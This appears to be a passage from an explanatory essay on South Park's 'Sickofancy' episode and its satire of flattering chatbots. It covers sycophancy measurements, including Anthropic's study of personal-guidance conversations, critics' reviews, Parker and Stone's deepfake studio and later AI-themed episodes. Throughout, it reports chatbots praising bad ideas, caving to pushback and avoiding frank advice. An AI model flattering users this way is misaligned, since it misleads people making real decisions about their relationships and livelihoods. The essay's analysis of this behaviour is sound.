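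For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined a million conversations with its chatbot Claude, a rival to ChatGPT, from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. No other subject stood out in this way, including careers and personal finance, which together made up more than a third of the personal guidance conversations. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, Randy might get franker advice about his farm than about his marriage.

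The 9% is not comparable with the 87% in Cheng and colleagues' study. They counted any clear approval of the user, deserved or not, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude praised too much, caved in or avoided speaking frankly. Anthropic also used its own model to grade its own product, though it did report that the rate doubled to 18% when users pushed back. It then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. When made to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not credit the new training data with the whole improvement.

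OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, a figure that partly reflects the model's absence from the free service. The company had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Cheng and colleagues' results on tone suggest that warmth may do little harm by itself. But none of the measurements above covers a ChatGPT model later than GPT-5, so they cannot establish whether the ChatGPT of late 2026 would still encourage Randy.

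### Why a screenshot proves little

People have tried to fill that gap with anecdotes. The "shit on a stick" exchange is the usual example of sycophancy, while in a contrary example ChatGPT advised a user against a terrible business idea. Both can be genuine, but neither shows how the chatbot usually behaves. At Anthropic's rate of 9%, the 38,000 guidance conversations would include about 3,400 sycophantic ones and more than 34,000 others, so anyone could find many examples of either kind. People also tend to post the replies that are funny or shocking.

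A screenshot also leaves out much of what produced the reply. The same question can get different answers on different tries, the company may have changed the model since, and the user may have set a tone or spent ten messages arguing before the part shown. A single reply, whether sensible or foolish, is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot usually behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

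A proper test of Sharon's complaint would need many business plans, some of them good, each tried in several new conversations. It would need good plans because a chatbot that rejected everything would be as useless to Randy as one that praised everything.

### A verdict on the four claims

The episode's claim that chatbots praise bad ideas was broadly true when it aired, though Parker's bot is more uniform than the real ones, which often took no side. The claim is unproven for today's ChatGPT. The claim that people like and trust flattery is well supported for personal conflicts, although the alternative tested was a scolding response. The programming students showed no such preference.

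Of the four claims, harm to relationships has the strongest support because three randomised experiments agree on it, but the effect in live chats was small compared with the breakdown of Randy's marriage. The claim that flattery leads to worse decisions matters most to the plot but has the weakest evidence, a single study of 24 students. The effect in that study was large and the students' mistakes looked much like Randy's, so the claim is probably right, though nobody has yet shown it for someone risking a farm.

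## How critics, viewers and commentators used the episode

The half-hour episode covered ChatGPT, ketamine, immigration raids, troops in Washington and executives lining up with gifts, and reviewers disagreed about which of these it was about. Most paid little attention to whether Parker had portrayed chatbots accurately.

### What reviewers took the target to be

In describing the episode, the Associated Press and SlashFilm put AI first, while The A.V. Club put the executives first. Bubbleblabber's *South Park “Sickofancy”* opens with the federal takeover of Washington and mentions ChatGPT later, in a list with the farm raids and the tech industry's taste for Patagonia sweaters. Mediaite named the targets as the tech industry, ICE and Trump's crackdown on crime in the capital.

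The disagreement is partly about what was newsworthy that week. The Associated Press called AI the episode's main subject but gave it half a sentence. The rest of its report covers the tanks, the gifts, and the quarrel between the show and the Trump administration. The White House had dismissed *South Park* as a fourth-rate show that no longer mattered, and Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, had complained about how the previous episode mocked her looks. Sharon swears at ChatGPT in the episode, but none of this coverage reports a response from its maker, OpenAI.

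The A.V. Club paid the most attention to Elon Musk's absence. Musk had voiced himself in three earlier episodes and had reportedly spent time with Parker and Stone socially, so the reviewer found it odd that the episode left him out when it showed Trump's technology friends. The review suggests that Randy could be a disguised Musk. If so, the season had gone back to using a regular character as a stand-in while it was attacking everyone else by name. That reading also weakens the AI satire a little, because Randy then represents one very rich man more than a typical ChatGPT user.

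### Realism and repetition

Wren Graves of the culture site Consequence liked how true to life the chatbot was. Since ChatGPT is "already programmed to kiss your ass", Graves asked, "do the writers even need to write a joke?" Zach Vasquez of The Guardian was also favourable but less enthusiastic, calling the treatment of people's overreliance on AI "refreshingly clear-eyed, if not particularly incendiary".

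Some viewers disliked much the same thing. Dexerto quotes one who called it the worst episode of *South Park* they had ever seen, disjointed and with "one joke theme the whole time". Dexerto replied that most episodes are built around a central gag and attributed the backlash to the show's attacks on Trump's supporters, although this viewer had said the complaint wasn't about Trump.

The complaint has some merit. The bot approves of everything, so each exchange with Randy repeats the last with a different bad idea. Graves's praise and the viewer's boredom are both reasonable reactions to that. Any variety has to come from the people using the bot, and one fan quoted by Dexerto singled out an example, enjoying how Satan manages his relationship with Trump through an app that "just can't stop agreeing".

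Bubbleblabber also doubted that the parody offered anything "brand-new", since the show had covered all of these subjects before, though it thought the queue of celebrities "carrying crappy gifts" was a scene for the ages. The criticism is fair about the subjects but less fair to the ChatGPT plot. "Deep Learning" had dealt mainly with people passing off a chatbot's writing as their own, and the only earlier joke about a bot agreeing with Randy was one short scene in the season premiere.

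SlashFilm rated the episode below the two before it, but some fans were enthusiastic about it for a reason unrelated to AI. SlashFilm's *South Park Season 27 Ends An 8-Year-Long Storyline And Fans Love It* describes fans welcoming the end of Tegridy Farms, a controversial storyline that had run since 2018.

### Did the episode change how people use ChatGPT?

BroBible makes the largest claim for the episode, in a headline that describes the portrayal as "seemingly impacting the way people use" ChatGPT. Italiano's article under that headline instead claims that the episode has seemingly changed people's opinions of the chatbot, which could happen without changing how often they use it.

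Italiano's main evidence is a post on X whose author said that ChatGPT had become "unusable" since they saw the episode. The post had about 5 million views when he wrote, and he took this as a sign that many people agreed. But a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Presumably some of those people agreed, others thought it was silly, and many scrolled past. By "unusable," the author could have meant that they had given up on ChatGPT, or that every reply now reminded them of Randy's phone and made them wince. The second seems likelier to me, since the post was a joke, and it would be a change in how ChatGPT sounded to them rather than in how often they used it.

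One popular reply took the post as proof that satire was working on "the stupid public" and concluded that "maybe we're not completely doomed", though one person's annoyance is weak evidence for either claim.

Italiano's other evidence is that viewers began pitching deliberately bad restaurant ideas to the real chatbot to see whether it would praise them. He reports that it was "failing" this test. This is a sensible way to check Parker's joke, but he doesn't say how many people tried it, how many ideas they pitched, or which model answered, so the result is only anecdotal. If the tests affected ChatGPT usage at all, they immediately increased it, since viewers had to open ChatGPT to take part.

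Italiano cites no survey or usage figures, so the claim about behaviour is unsupported, though not refuted. Testing it would require daily counts of users or messages from before and after 20 August, compared with the trend up to then and with rival chatbots that the episode didn't mention. Even good counts would be difficult to interpret, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model and then its tone in the two weeks before the broadcast, and American students were going back to school. A survey might do better by asking people who had and hadn't seen the episode whether they now discount ChatGPT's praise or ask it for criticism more often. Total traffic would not show those changes in use.

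### Where commentators put the blame

Most of the writers who connected the episode to wider arguments about AI were entertainment journalists, and most of them described a problem with users. TheWrap wrote of "people's overreliance on AI", The A.V. Club of "people's reliance on ChatGPT", and SlashFilm of its "rampant usage". Vasquez's remark is also about overreliance. These writers treat ChatGPT as a bad habit that users can break as Randy does, by handing over the phone.

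A smaller group blamed the product. The Cornell Daily Sun wrote that the show was parodying the "foolish, obsequious nature" of AI chatbots, and Dexerto connected the plot to OpenAI's own admission that ChatGPT had been sycophantic. Graves went furthest by using the word "programmed", which implies that the developer is responsible. The word is imprecise, since the behaviour comes largely from training, but Graves was right to hold the developer responsible.

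Critics paid much more attention to the company's motives after "Deep Learning" in 2023 than after "Sickofancy" in 2025. Verdict highlighted the charge in Stan's closing speech that Big Tech had rushed AI to the public to get ahead. Far Out's *The brand new 'South Park' episode was partly written by AI* interpreted the same speech as an argument for open-source AI and a criticism of corporations for hoarding the technology, not of the technology itself. The coverage most likely differed because reviewers write about what is on the screen, and Parker's 2023 episode included a speech about companies while his 2025 episode featured a foolish husband.

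The argument about loneliness started before "Sickofancy" aired. CinemaBlend published its essay on the premiere's bedroom scene when the season was one episode old. Its author worried that people were turning to chatbots in place of therapists and becoming "more separate than ever", but admitted to asking ChatGPT how to cook a steak, a question with a clearer right answer than one about a marriage. The author also guessed that Randy, being stubborn and rather alone, was the character most likely to fall for a chatbot that would "lean his way no matter what". The essay isn't commentary on "Sickofancy", but it shows that at least one viewer had already taken the point from a few seconds of the premiere.

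Commentators also differed over how the chatbot plot relates to the one in Washington. TheWrap compared Randy's "sycophant machine" to Trump's "human sycophants of his own". On this reading, the episode is about flattery, with ChatGPT and Tim Cook as two examples. The Cornell columnist instead treated the chatbot as one of several "seemingly non-political" subjects into which the season worked Trump to show how far he had got into everyday life. The next episode did the same with the craze for Labubu dolls. If so, the episode used ChatGPT because it was topical, and another fad could have taken its place. TheWrap's reading is more convincing because ChatGPT tells Randy that his ideas are good, which a fad like Labubu dolls could not do.

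### The rumour that ChatGPT wrote it

After the broadcast, someone shared a screenshot of a *South Park* credit naming Trey Parker and ChatGPT as writers, and suggested that the new episode was "written by ChatGPT, too". Others agreed, and one said it was obvious because the episode wasn't funny even though it centered on Randy.

The credit in the screenshot is genuine, but it comes from "Deep Learning", an episode then two and a half years old, for which Parker used ChatGPT to write a deliberately clumsy ending. It is not evidence that AI wrote "Sickofancy". Dexerto traced the rumour to that joke and said that the show does not use AI to write its content. Some of the people repeating the claim probably only meant that the script was bad, since "AI-written" had become an insult, and a tempting one for an episode about a machine that produces empty phrases.

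### Parker and Stone's own AI company

A better-founded charge is that Parker and Stone are in the AI business themselves. They own Deep Voodoo, a studio that makes deepfakes, which are videos that use AI to imitate a real person's face. Xfire's *South Park uses ChatGPT to make fun of itself and AI* says the studio launched in 2020 and calls it ironic that its owners mock AI. According to Far Out, the studio received a $20 million investment in December 2022. Both articles are about "Deep Learning", but critics could make the same point in 2025, when the season premiere included a deepfake of Trump stumbling naked through a desert.

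The charge of hypocrisy is weak against "Sickofancy." Parker's complaint in that episode is that a chatbot misleads the person who confides in it, and a deepfake in a comedy show doesn't advise anyone. Parker and Stone's deepfake company, Deep Voodoo, does show that they don't object to generative AI as such. They evidently like some uses and dislike others, which fits Far Out's reading of Stan's speech. The charge is stronger against the episode they made twelve weeks later.

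### "Sora Not Sorry" and after

In November 2025, *South Park* satirized OpenAI again, this time over its video generator, Sora 2. *On South Park, Donald Trump and JD Vance Just Want to Know What Love Is* (Young, 2025) recounts the plot of the episode, "Sora Not Sorry". A schoolboy, Butters, makes a humiliating fake video of his ex-girlfriend, Red. She retaliates with one in which Totoro, a character from the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, assaults him. A detective mistakes the footage for evidence of a real crime, but the people from Ghibli are angry about how easily Butters made his Totoro. They tell him that hundreds of artists need three years to make Totoro, and that he made his version in two minutes.

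The harm falls on different people this time. Randy brings trouble on himself and his family, but Red never asked to be in a video. The closest parallel to Randy's chatbot is a subplot in which the investor Peter Thiel, who is holding Cartman captive, sends Cartman's mother AI-generated clips of her son so that she won't worry. Like Randy, she is soothed by something false. But Thiel is deceiving her on purpose, and she has no way of knowing that a machine is involved, whereas Randy knows he is talking to ChatGPT.

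At the end, the detectives find real footage of Trump in bed with his vice-president, JD Vance, and Trump dismisses it as "all Sora 2". The joke is that convincing fakes also help people deny something true. The A.V. Club, in *South Park's reality devolves into full-on White House slashfic*, considered this one of the show's more potent combinations of a weekly topic with the running Trump story. Rowles (2025), in *'South Park' Makes a Salient Point in an Unwatchable Episode*, agreed that the point was effective but wished he could unsee the episode.

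Deep Voodoo is awkward for its owners here, because they were attacking a tool for putting real people into invented scenes less than four months after their own show had done the same to the president. They could reply that a satirist mocking a head of state differs from a boy degrading a classmate, and that nobody mistook the Trump video for news. I think that reply works well for Red's case but less well for the complaint about cheap copies, because a studio that sells deepfakes has a commercial reason to dislike an app that produces them in two minutes.

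In 2026 the show moved from AI products to the data centres that run them. *'South Park' Revives AI Deepfake Trump* (Ray, 2026) describes an episode from 30 September in which billionaires' data centres keep cutting off Butters's electricity while he is trying to watch television. In another, from 25 November, a data centre interrupts the whole town's games of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. *'South Park' Lampoons 'GTA VI,' AI and Chinese Spies in Latest Episode* (Yee, 2026) describes an angry crowd going to city hall to shout at the mayor about the power cut. These residents could object to the industry without ever having used a chatbot. Parker and Stone were still using AI themselves, and the September episode also brought back their deepfake of Trump.
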